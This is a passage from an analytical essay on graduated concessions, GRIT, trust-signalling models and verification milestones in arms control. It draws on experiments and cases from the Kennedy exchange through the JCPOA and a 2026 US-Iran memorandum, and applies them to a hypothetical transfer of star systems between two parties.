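| Baseline | 3.8% | 33% | 46% |
| Larger loss if cheated | 15% | 27% | 31% |
| Smaller gain from trust | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller gain, and three computers that always cheat | 42% | 13% | 1% |

Only the differences in the baseline game and in the game with cheating computers were statistically significant. Kartal and colleagues conclude that gradual trust helps when cheats are common and the gains are small, but can waste opportunities otherwise. Receivers tended to reciprocate high trust more often in the all-or-nothing game. One explanation the researchers offer is that being tested weakens people's willingness to behave well.

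A is in the sender's position, however, and the joint figures include the profits of receivers who cheated. For senders alone, starting small cost little and sometimes prevented a substantial loss. In the baseline game, they got 8 percent of their possible gain with gradual trust and 12 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Against the cheating computers, they roughly broke even under gradual trust but lost the equivalent of 14 percent of the possible gain under all-or-nothing trust.

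### Fear, temptation and irreversibility

Gradualism had a larger effect in an experiment at Renmin University of China in July 2010, with 256 people in groups of four. In each round, each person either paid a set stake or paid nothing. If all four paid, each got back double the stake. Otherwise, those who had paid lost their money. Eighteen groups faced a high stake, usually 14 points, for all 12 rounds. Another 18 had a stake of 2 points for six rounds and then the high stake, and 18 more started at 2 points, with the stake rising by 2 points a round. In the final round, all four members paid in 61 percent of the groups whose stake had risen gradually, 33 percent of those whose stake had jumped and 17 percent of those that had started with the high stake.

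When the experimenters mixed the players into new groups, those whose stakes had risen in small steps were at first 12 percentage points more likely than the others to pay. The difference shrank as they found that their new partners did not always pay. Nobody in this game could profit by withholding a stake when the others had paid, so a player's only reason to withhold was the fear that someone else would. The experiment shows that small steps can overcome this fear, but it did not test whether they protect against players who cooperate early in order to cheat later.

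In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does gain by cheating. Furusawa and Kawakami cite an experiment by James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson in which pairs of people played the game twice. The larger the second stake was relative to the first, the more often people cooperated in the first round. But cooperation was low in rounds where the stakes were high, which is consistent with the objection about patient cheats.

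Unlike the previous two experiments, *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested concessions that players cannot take back, using pairs who contributed repeatedly to a public good. Irreversibility made players contribute less in the early periods, which is consistent with Lockwood and Thomas's theory. It also made any gap between the two players' initial contributions last longer, so a party in A's position that opens generously may stay ahead of its partner's contributions for a long time. When players could see each other's contributions only imperfectly, they found it harder to respond to each other and contributed less throughout.

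### Steps under flawed terms

All of these schedules give both sides a reason to perform, even when the terms are flawed. Suppose A's delegate thinks B's systems are worth 2 units each to A, and A believes it, but they are worth only 0.5. At 40 percent a round, both sides deliver on time, A loses half a unit on every system exchanged, and after five rounds A's exposure is 92 percent.

Some flaws become apparent during the exchange. A can examine the systems it receives and may find after the first round that they are poor. It learns much less about the systems it gives away.

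The order of the steps matters too. Suppose 100 systems are transferred in seven tranches, and each check between tranches has a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw. A's expected exposure is 21 percent if the tranches double from 1 system to 32 and end with 37, 44 percent if they are equal, and 71 percent if the doubling schedule is reversed, starting at 37 and ending at 1. Shrinking steps protect best against a partner tempted to cheat near the end, but they are the worst choice if the terms are flawed, because most of the systems are transferred before anyone has had much time to look for the flaw.

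Tranches can grow at first and shrink later. In the swap of systems, with a reputation worth one system at stake, the parties could exchange 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 18, 23, 13, 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Neither side would gain by cheating at any point, and A's expected exposure to flawed terms would be 18 percent, compared with 25 percent for 13 equal tranches. A cheat who cared nothing for its reputation or for later tranches could still wait for the largest tranche and take its 23 systems. If each check had only a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, expected exposure would be 76 percent.

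## Graduated reciprocal concessions in arms control

The schedules described so far require both sides to agree on terms before either acts. Rivals who distrust each other may never reach an agreement, because each waits for the other to concede first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States break this deadlock by making small concessions to the Soviet Union without a treaty. He called the strategy GRIT, for Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse.

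### Osgood's rules

Six of the book's rules appear in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987). The first is that early concessions should be small, because the rival may take them and give nothing back, and that later ones can grow as the rival responds. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed. It can be hard to find a step that meets both conditions.

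The initiator should announce each step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the rival to respond. Without the announcement, the rival might mistake a withdrawal for a budget cut or a sign of weakness. The public invitation also puts some pressure on the rival to answer. But the initiator should not demand a promise in advance, since each side would then go back to waiting for the other to commit first. *Unilateral Initiatives* points out that no international agreement produced the arms race. Each side built weapons on its own and the other responded, and Osgood hoped concessions could work the same way.

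The initiator should also keep going for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at first. A suspicious government will probably see a single concession as a trick, but it may find a long series harder to dismiss. Osgood's other rules were to vary the field and location of the steps, make them hard to predict, and be sincere, because he thought allies and enemies would soon notice insincerity.

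GRIT does not require the initiator to tolerate exploitation. *Arms Control without Treaties?* (George Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compares several strategies. In that comparison, the GRIT player continues if the rival merely fails to respond, but probably retaliates if the rival takes advantage of a concession. The initiator therefore has to keep the means to retaliate. *Just GRIT and Bear It* (Bidgood, 2021), which proposes using GRIT to revive US-Russian arms control, notes that Osgood restated his criteria in 1980 and put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator against defection.

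### GRIT and its alternatives

Bunn and Holloway use nuclear warheads to illustrate how GRIT differs from two other strategies. Under GRIT, a government announces that it has taken 50 warheads off its missiles, says it plans to remove more, and invites its rival to do something similar. Under tit-for-tat, it removes 50 warheads, says so, and removes more only if the rival follows. It can also offer to remove 100 warheads if the rival removes 100. A negotiated schedule goes further than any of these, because a treaty sets out what each side must do and usually how the other can check.

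| | First move | If the rival does nothing | What counts as an adequate return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | A concession, announced as part of a series | The initiator makes more concessions for a while | The rival chooses, and need not match the concession |
| Tit-for-tat | A single concession | The initiator stops | The rival chooses something equivalent |
| Conditional offer | A promise to act if the rival does | The offer lapses | The initiator specifies it |
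| Negotiated schedule | A signed agreement | The rival is in breach | The agreement specifies it |

Persistence makes GRIT more likely than tit-for-tat to start cooperation with a friendly rival, but it also loses more to a hostile one. Suppose A gives B one star system at a time. A friendly B has a 30 percent chance of responding to each step, because its officials are slow or suspicious, and a hostile B never responds. Under tit-for-tat, A gives up one system and has a 30 percent chance of starting cooperation with a friendly B. If A is willing to take five steps, the chance rises to 83 percent, but a hostile B gets five systems. If B is as likely to be friendly as hostile, the extra steps are worth taking only if A values cooperation at more than about 11 systems. That threshold rises to about 71 systems if there is only a 10 percent chance that B is friendly.

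According to quantitative studies cited by Bunn and Holloway, GRIT has been much more effective than tit-for-tat in international relations, because one friendly act without a request for a response seems too weak to overcome bureaucratic inertia. But in their history of American and Soviet concessions, all but one of those that drew a response between 1957 and 1972 were conditional. Leaders could defend conditional offers more easily at home, and secret talks beforehand usually gave them some idea of how the rival would react. The exception was the tacit understanding that neither side would attack the other's reconnaissance satellites, which began as tit-for-tat.

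### Experiments with a simulated rival

In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991), 40 men and 40 women played a prisoner's dilemma that the experimenter described as an arms race, with six options instead of the usual two. Their simulated opponent used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without explicit communication. Subjects cooperated more with GRIT than with tit-for-tat, and most when the GRIT player communicated. They also took advantage of the GRIT player more often, although communication reduced their use of deception against it.

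*Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) tested how retaliation affects later attempts at conciliation. Sixty women threatened a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When a subject imposed the penalty, the opponent could retaliate by 0, 5, 10 or 20 points. It then began sending honest promises to cooperate. In the first block of trials after that, subjects who had lost ten points to retaliation, the same as the penalty they imposed, cooperated more than those who had lost 5 or 20. This supports the idea that a conciliatory player should be able to retaliate, and suggests that it should do so in proportion.

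GRIT may work even on competitive people. Stone (1996), in *Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms-Race*, tested it on 40 subjects classified as cooperators or competitors, and both groups responded cooperatively. But with so few subjects, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

These studies show how people respond to GRIT, but provide little evidence about what it is like to use it. A simulated rival loses nothing when a subject exploits it, and has no generals or voters who might force it to stop making concessions. It also cannot misread the subject's behavior, because it follows a script. The promises in Lindskold's experiment were honest by design, so the subjects' willingness to believe them doesn't show whether people can tell honest promises from false ones. A's delegate would have to judge whether B's promises were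 honest.

### The Kennedy experiment

On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union in a speech at American University. He announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not test them there either. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, negotiators had agreed to set up a hotline between the two governments.

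The Soviet Union also paused its tests, and Khrushchev accepted the principle of a limited test ban, which Bunn and Holloway call a major concession. The two sides soon negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left them free to test underground. A critic quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly complained that the treaty's ultimate effect was to legitimise testing. Both governments could comply fully with the treaty and keep testing, which would defeat its purpose for anyone who wanted nuclear testing to end.

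The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this exchange the Kennedy experiment. By autumn it had begun to stall, and he thought its success was partly why. The Soviet Union was offering initiatives of its own, so Washington had to respond or weaken the new spirit of cooperation. It also risked losing control of the process. The administration thought Western hopes for further measures were too high. West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching.

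Matthew Bunn points out that Etzioni's account missed later steps under President Lyndon Johnson. After private talks, the two sides froze their military budgets and cut actual or planned production of material for nuclear weapons. They also withdrew about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies. The exchange ended after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964 and the war in Vietnam escalated.

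It is unclear how much of this followed GRIT. Matthew Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers, including a copy sent to him from Ann Arbor. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The test halt was also conditional, which Osgood did not require. The events of 1963 show that a public concession can start a series of others between rivals who have just had a scare, but they were not a planned trial of Osgood's rules.

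Both sides could take back everything they gave up. The United States could have resumed atmospheric tests, and either government could have sent its troops back to Germany, so each could have ended the exchange without losing much.

### The withdrawals of 1988 and 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev took a larger risk in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men in two years and would withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He did not make these cuts conditional on a response, and they went further than the most ambitious NATO proposal in 14 years of negotiations over conventional forces. Bunn and Holloway classify the cuts as GRIT and credit them with more important long-term results than any other measure they cover.

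NATO responded by offering to limit combat aircraft, which it had previously refused to discuss, and by giving up a new nuclear missile planned for Germany. But Soviet commanders complained that the West would not consider cutting its naval forces, where it was furthest ahead. Many Soviet conservatives came to see the whole process as a disaster. Once the Communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen, Moscow could not easily have sent the divisions back.

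In the autumn of 1991, the Soviet government was losing control of its republics, and its short-range nuclear weapons were scattered across them. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store more than 1,000 others. He also took American bombers off alert. Bush suggested that Gorbachev do the same, but did not make his own steps depend on it.

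Gorbachev answered eight days later and went further, promising to withdraw all Soviet non-strategic nuclear weapons from regional outposts and naval vessels to central bases. More than 10,000 weapons were expected to move, and Gorbachev said they would be dismantled. He also took bombers and about 500 long-range missiles off alert and accepted Bush's proposal for negotiations, which eventually produced the START II treaty. Bush's concession may have influenced him less than the timing suggests, because the Soviet Union had already begun withdrawing weapons from the non-Russian republics and had its own reasons to secure them.

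No treaty required the initial steps, and they included no verification. Good evidence showed that Moscow kept its promise to withdraw Soviet weapons from the non-Russian republics and the territory of its former allies. But when Bunn and Holloway published their study in February 1998, the two governments still had no comprehensive agreement on how to verify the number of weapons they had dismantled or account for the nuclear material inside. The two countries were reportedly dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year. President Boris Yeltsin had offered to let the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor a new storage building for warhead components, but negotiations had not succeeded.

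The steps that were easiest to verify were also the easiest to reverse. Bush could have sent the withdrawn weapons back to Europe if Gorbachev had not responded, and either side could have put its bombers back on alert. Dismantling a warhead is harder to undo, but a country that keeps the main components can build another. Disposing of the nuclear material would be closer to permanent.

### What a concession reveals

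In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) developed a theory of when a concession should reassure a rival. Its central result is that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A concession is informative only if an untrustworthy party would be less likely to make it.

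Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is trustworthy, and a trustworthy B would certainly make a particular concession. If an untrustworthy B would certainly make it too, A learns nothing when B makes it. If an untrustworthy B would make it half the time, the concession should raise A's estimate to 33 percent, and if only one time in ten, to 71 percent.

Khrushchev's troop cuts revealed little about Soviet intentions. Between 1953 and 1961 he reduced the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration replied that economic conditions had forced the cuts on him and that they mattered little in an age of nuclear weapons. If so, a hostile Soviet Union would have made the same cuts. Gorbachev's withdrawals were harder to dismiss. The chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that, if the Soviet Union carried them out, the threat of a surprise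 conventional attack on Western Europe would virtually disappear. A government planning such an attack would have had much more to lose by withdrawing.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes Kydd's model as a two-round game. Both sides choose at the same time whether to cooperate, see what the other did, and choose again.

| Outcome | Trustworthy side gets | Untrustworthy side gets |
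|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

First-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by α, so α measures how large the first round is compared with the second. Let t be the probability each side assigns to the other being trustworthy. An untrustworthy side gives up α by cooperating in the first round, whatever the other side does. If its cooperation convinces a trustworthy rival, the untrustworthy side can cheat in the second round and get 2. Pretending to be trustworthy therefore gains it 2t on average in the second round, so it will not pretend if α is greater than 2t.

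A trustworthy side gains α in the first round by cooperating with another trustworthy side, and loses α by cooperating with an untrustworthy one. It also gains a chance t of getting 2 in the second round. It will cooperate as long as α(1 − 2t) is less than 2t. When t is below one half, a first-round concession therefore separates the two types if

2t < α < 2t/(1 − 2t).

| Initial trust (t) | Smallest first round that reveals the type | Largest that a trustworthy side will risk |
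|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% of the second | 2.04% of the second |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 33% | 67% | 200% |

Kydd is optimistic mainly because a suitable first round exists at any level of trust above zero. But the range of suitable sizes is very narrow when trust is low. If A and B each put the chance that the other is trustworthy at 10 percent, the first round must be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the later deal. An untrustworthy B has reason to pretend to be trustworthy in a smaller round, and even a trustworthy B will refuse the risk of a larger one. A long relationship could begin with a much smaller step, provided each step was large enough compared with the next.

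Yoder and Haynes tested this game on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played against each other for money. The chance that a player was trustworthy was one third, one half or two thirds. Trustworthy players made less than 60 percent of all first-round concessions when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 percent when it was worth twice as much as the second. The first figure is not much more than their share of the players, which would be about half if the three probabilities were used equally often.

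Large concessions were more informative, but trustworthy players made fewer of them. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's model predicts. Even then, when initial trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate. Low initial trust hindered real people much more than the perfectly rational players in the model.

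### When mistrust is not the problem

GRIT assumes that both sides want an agreement and that mistrust prevents it. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, argues that this was untrue of the 1955 disarmament talks. By May, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty, but declassified American documents suggest that the United States did not want one. Game theorists call this situation Deadlock because at least one side prefers an arms race to mutual disarmament, and so has no reason to cooperate even if it trusts the other completely. Evangelista points to the domestic coalitions that favored arming, which further Soviet concessions might not have changed.

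Critics also doubt that restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, found virtually no evidence that other powers had matched American restraint on nuclear weapons and missile defense since the late 1960s. They quote Harold Brown, the American defense secretary in 1979, on Soviet spending: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

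This evidence is a good reason to doubt that a rival will follow quiet restraint, but it is a weaker objection to GRIT, because Osgood wanted concessions that the rival could recognise as such. Bunn and Holloway leave the American limits on missile numbers between 1966 and 1979 out of their history because the United States was adding warheads to its missiles at the time and, as far as they know, never invited a Soviet response. The exchange of 1963 also falls outside the critics' period, and Gorbachev's response in 1991 is hard to reconcile with the claim that restraint never brings restraint, even if he had other reasons for responding as he did.

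### When the delegate misreads the rival

GRIT works best when a delegate mistakes a trustworthy rival for a hostile one. If A's delegate wrongly believes that B will break any agreement, A can share some survey data or lift a trade restriction, explain why, and see what B does. A gives up little by doing this, and B's response may correct the delegate's mistake.

GRIT helps less if the delegate mistakes a hostile B for a trustworthy one. Under Osgood's rules, B chooses how to respond, and the delegate must judge whether the response is good enough. B might close a training center that it no longer needed, and a hopeful delegate could treat this as a first step towards abandoning the practice. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that the receiver of a concession often does not know which issue motivated it, and so cannot tell what it implies about the issues the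 receiver cares about most. A could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which responses would count, though this would make GRIT more like a conditional offer.

The delegate may also misjudge how much B stands to gain later. Suppose A and B each think the other has a 20 percent chance of being trustworthy, and the delegate proposes a first round that it believes is worth half as much as the second. According to the model, only a trustworthy B would cooperate. But if the second round is worth twice as much to B as the delegate thinks, an untrustworthy B will cooperate too. The delegate will take B's cooperation as proof that B is trustworthy, when the chance is still only 20 percent. Bidgood cites a related objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, who argues that nothing in GRIT ensures a rival who behaves well in early rounds will still do so when the stakes are higher.

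If the terms are flawed, an honest response from B can make matters worse, because it prompts A to make a larger concession. On the doubling schedule described earlier, A would have given up 63 systems after six steps, even if B had answered each step with a real concession. The two sides also don't bargain over the size of a unilateral step. Gorbachev withdrew more than NATO had asked for, and B would have no reason to tell A that it would have been satisfied with less.

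Because A has not signed a schedule, it has no legal obligation to B and can stop if it discovers the mistake, without breaking an agreement or asking a court to annul one. Stopping may still be politically difficult after a public announcement, as the Kennedy administration found when hopes for further measures grew. Osgood's strategy limits losses partly because the initiator can reverse its early steps, but A could not take back a star system once it had handed it over.

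## Verification milestones

Before A hands over the next tranche, it needs to know whether B is keeping its promise. A verification milestone makes each handover depend on a check. It has four parts: a condition, somebody to check it, something the other side releases if the condition is met, and a consequence if it isn't. In A's agreement, the condition might be that B has gone a year without the practice. Neutral inspectors would check whether it had. If B passed, A would release ten more systems, and if B failed, all transfers would stop.

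### Missed violations and false alarms

Inspectors can miss a violation by passing B when it has broken its promise, or raise a false alarm by failing B when it has kept its promise. With the same instruments, a stricter test leads to fewer missed violations but more false alarms.

Suppose the practice makes B's factories use more power, and the inspectors take one reading a year. The readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 if B abstains and 2 if it does not. The inspectors fail B whenever the reading is above a cutoff, so a lower cutoff makes the test stricter. A releases the first of ten equal tranches before any check, and a single failure ends the agreement.

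| Cutoff | Missed violations | False alarms | Expected exposure if B always cheats | Chance that an honest B gets all 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% | 20% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 14% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 31% | 11% | 4% |

Lowering the cutoff from 2 to 1 saves A about eight systems if B cheats. But an honest B will then probably lose the deal before the end, because it has to pass nine checks in a row. If A initially put the chance of cheating at 10 percent, 63 percent of first-year alarms would be false at a cutoff of 1, compared with 29 percent at a cutoff of 2.

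A can do better by keeping the cutoff at 1 but taking a second reading after any failure, and stopping only if B fails both. The false alarm rate falls to 2.5 percent, about the same as with a single test at a cutoff of 2, but the inspectors miss only 29 percent of violations instead of 50 percent. This works only if the readings are independent, and a badly calibrated meter will probably give the same wrong reading twice.

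### The Iran nuclear deal of 2015

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising that share. Most power stations need 3 to 5 percent and a bomb needs about 90, and the same centrifuges can produce either. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The JCPOA tied its steps to a sequence of named days.

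| Day | Date | What brought it about | What was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day | October 18, 2015 | 90 days had passed since the UN Security Council endorsed the deal | All sides began preparing |
| Implementation Day | January 16, 2016 | Inspectors reported that Iran had completed its initial steps | Most nuclear-related sanctions ended or went into suspension |
| Transition Day | October 18, 2023 | Eight years had passed since Adoption Day | The EU and the United States would end further sanctions |
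| Termination Day | October 18, 2025 | Ten years had passed since Adoption Day | The Security Council would close the matter, unless UN sanctions had returned |

Implementation Day was fully a verification milestone, because Iran got no relief until the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, verified that it had completed a list of physical steps. Transition Day could have come early if the IAEA had concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Without that conclusion, it would still come after eight years, whatever Iran had done. When the date arrived, Iran was far outside the agreement's limits, and the Europeans kept their remaining sanctions despite the schedule.

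To reach Implementation Day, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and put the rest into storage under IAEA seal. It shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium. It also took the core vessel out of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for a bomb, and filled it with concrete. For 15 years it was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. (The Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025) gives ten years for the enrichment limit, but that was the term of the main cap on centrifuges.)

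In return, the Security Council ended its earlier sanctions resolutions, and the EU lifted its oil embargo. The United States suspended its secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for doing business with Iran, but kept most of the restrictions on its own companies. Iran regained access to money frozen abroad, and the American treasury secretary expected about $50 billion of it to be usable. Iran's oil exports roughly doubled.

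Iran's performance got closer scrutiny than that of the other governments. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges. The other governments could show that they had repealed or suspended their sanctions, but many foreign banks still avoided Iran for fear of American penalties. No independent body was responsible for certifying that relief had reached the Iranian economy, and no Iranian concession was conditional on such a finding. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had feared from the start that the United States would lock Iran into the deal without meaningfully lifting sanctions.

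### Exit and snapback

The IAEA's reports showed Iran keeping to the main limits. In 2016 Iran twice exceeded its allowance of 130 tonnes of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, by less than a tonne, and corrected this by sending some abroad. If the deal had required termination after any breach, these small excesses would have ended it within a year.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and had restored the suspended sanctions by November. He objected to the deal's terms, including its expiry dates and lack of limits on missiles, so a clean inspection report could not have changed his mind. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about another year, then began exceeding them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. When the obituary appeared, Iran reportedly still had about 400 kilograms of uranium at that level.

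The parties had prepared a remedy for a breach by Iran, known as snapback. Any of them could notify the Security Council of significant non-performance, without an inspector first confirming the breach. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran if another permanent member wanted the sanctions back.

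The power to restore UN sanctions was due to lapse on Termination Day, so Britain, France and Germany had to use it before then. They triggered it in late August 2025, after offering to wait if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks. The sanctions returned on September 28, three weeks before the deadline. Iran, Russia and China called the move illegitimate. Iran had no comparable way to restore the relief it lost in 2018. Allies of Hassan Rouhani, the president who made the deal, argue that paragraph 36 let Iran respond by expanding enrichment, but the paragraph only allowed Iran to withdraw its own concessions.

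### Who bore the exposure

| Concession | Made by | Could the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping uranium to Russia | Iran | It could not recover the material, but it could enrich more, and did |
| Storing centrifuges | Iran | Yes |
| Filling the Arak core vessel with concrete | Iran | No, though it could build another |
| Admitting inspectors | Iran | Yes, but it could not erase what they had learned |
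| Lifting sanctions | The other parties | Yes, as they did in 2018 and 2025 |
| Releasing money and allowing oil sales | The other parties | Not once Iran had received and spent the money |

Iran was at risk first because it had to act before Implementation Day. If the other parties had then refused to lift sanctions, Iran would have been left with an unusable reactor vessel and a much smaller stock of enriched uranium. Afterwards the other parties were at risk too, because they could not recover the money Iran earned from each month of oil sales.

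Neither side gave up anything as irreplaceable as a star system. Iran kept most of its centrifuges and all of its expertise, and ended up closer to a bomb than it had been in 2015. Western governments that see this as a failure of verification are partly right, because inspectors had verified that the centrifuges were in storage, and Iran could easily take them out again. But Iran also needed that option, because it would have had much less to bargain with after the United States left the agreement if it had destroyed them.

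Rouhani's camp estimates that the failure to revive the deal cost Iran $1 trillion, and blames hardliners for it. Such economic losses are also permanent, although exposure does not include them.

### North Korea and chemical weapons

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze a small reactor and a plant that could extract plutonium from its spent fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the sites. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and arranged for an international consortium to build two power reactors of a type less suited to producing material for bombs, with a target date of 2003.

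The main milestone was set for when a significant part of the reactor project was complete. North Korea would then have to account fully for its nuclear past before receiving the key nuclear components. This kept the most sensitive delivery until after the hardest check, but it also meant that for years nobody tested whether North Korea would submit to that check.

The agreement broke down first. In October 2002, American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment program, which it denied. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its plutonium program. It tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had correctly found that the plutonium sites were frozen, but they had no general right to search for enrichment, a different route to a bomb. The Iranian deal covered both routes and gave inspectors much wider access.

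The freeze also became partly irreversible, though nobody intended it. The two larger reactors decayed while work was suspended, and North Korea never finished them. A party that plans to resume a suspended activity should therefore consider what will still work by then.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, required states to destroy 1 percent of their most dangerous category of weapons within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the destruction, which the convention defines as an essentially irreversible process. Using percentages put large and small stockpiles on the same relative schedule, and the early deadlines showed whether a state could do the work at all.

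If A transferred its systems in the same proportions, the tranches would be 1, 19, 25 and 55 percent. With a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw between tranches, its expected exposure to flawed terms would be 45 percent, compared with 63 percent for four equal tranches. But the last tranche is more than half the total, so a patient cheat would have a good reason to wait.

The two largest possessors both missed the final deadline, even after the five-year extension the Convention allowed. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Cost, technical difficulty and local opposition to destruction plants explain much of the delay. The other members let them continue under closer reporting. This was sensible, because missing a deadline is weak evidence of bad faith when the work is hard, and expelling a state that was slowly destroying its weapons would have helped nobody.

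A percentage also depends on the state honestly declaring its total, because inspectors can correctly certify that 100 percent of a declared stockpile has been eliminated while undeclared weapons remain. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material, all of which left the country or was destroyed there. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin in 2017.

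### The US-Iran memorandum of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Pakistan mediated a memorandum of understanding, which the American and Iranian presidents signed on June 17, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), though some reports give June 18. The two governments had 60 days to negotiate a final deal, which they could extend by mutual consent.

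American officials presented the memorandum with Iran as a set of milestones. In a briefing, one compared it to a dial, saying Washington would turn up the economic relief if Iran behaved better (Treene, Liptak and Salem, *US releases official agreement with Iran*). Another said Iran would get sanctions relief to the extent that it performed on the nuclear questions (JNS, *Senior US official reveals text of Iran MOU for first time*).

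The text only partly supports this description. Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) reproduces the 14 paragraphs as an official read them aloud. The paragraphs set different conditions for different kinds of relief.

| Relief for Iran | When it was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers for oil exports | Immediately on signing | The US Treasury issued a licence on June 22 and revoked it on July 7 |
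| End of the naval blockade | Starting on signing and complete within 30 days, as Iran restored shipping | The United States reimposed the blockade on July 14 |
| Access to frozen funds | On implementation, by procedures still to be agreed | An American official said around July 1 that none had been released |
| End of sanctions | On a schedule in the final deal, linked to the nuclear terms | The two sides reached no final deal |

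The oil waivers did not depend on performance. Iran had to make its best efforts to provide safe passage through the strait, but the text did not specify whether ships needed Iran's permission. The parties agreed to set up a body to monitor the memorandum but did not specify its members or powers. This part of the deal took effect at once, although the parties had set no procedure for deciding whether one of them had failed to comply and had not agreed on the consequences.

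All three gaps mattered within three weeks, and each government judged for itself that the other had violated the memorandum. Boxerman reports in *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal* that Iranian officials relied on ambiguous wording to claim that some ships were passing without their permission, and that Iran fired on some of them. On July 7, after attacks on three tankers, Washington revoked the oil licence and struck targets in Iran. *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* quotes an American official who told CBS News that the memorandum was "entirely performance-based". Iran's deputy foreign minister called the revocation a breach.

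The Treasury limited what it could lose. *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026), from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, set the first licence to expire automatically on August 21. The replacement licence, OFAC's *General License X1* (2026), gave traders until July 17 to wind down existing deals and required them to put any payment to a sanctioned Iranian party into a blocked account in the United States. But the original licence had allowed dollar payments to Iran, according to The National Law Review, and Washington could not recall money Iran had already received.

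The frozen funds remained more fully under American control. On June 29 Iran's president announced that $6 billion held in Qatar would be released, but American officials denied that any had been. According to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran has not yet gained access to 6 bln dollars of assets*, citing the *New York Post*, Iran wanted a lump sum, while Washington wanted to pay suppliers of humanitarian goods in stages as negotiations progressed. If Iran had received the lump sum in June, the United States could have lost control of all $6 billion before the truce collapsed.

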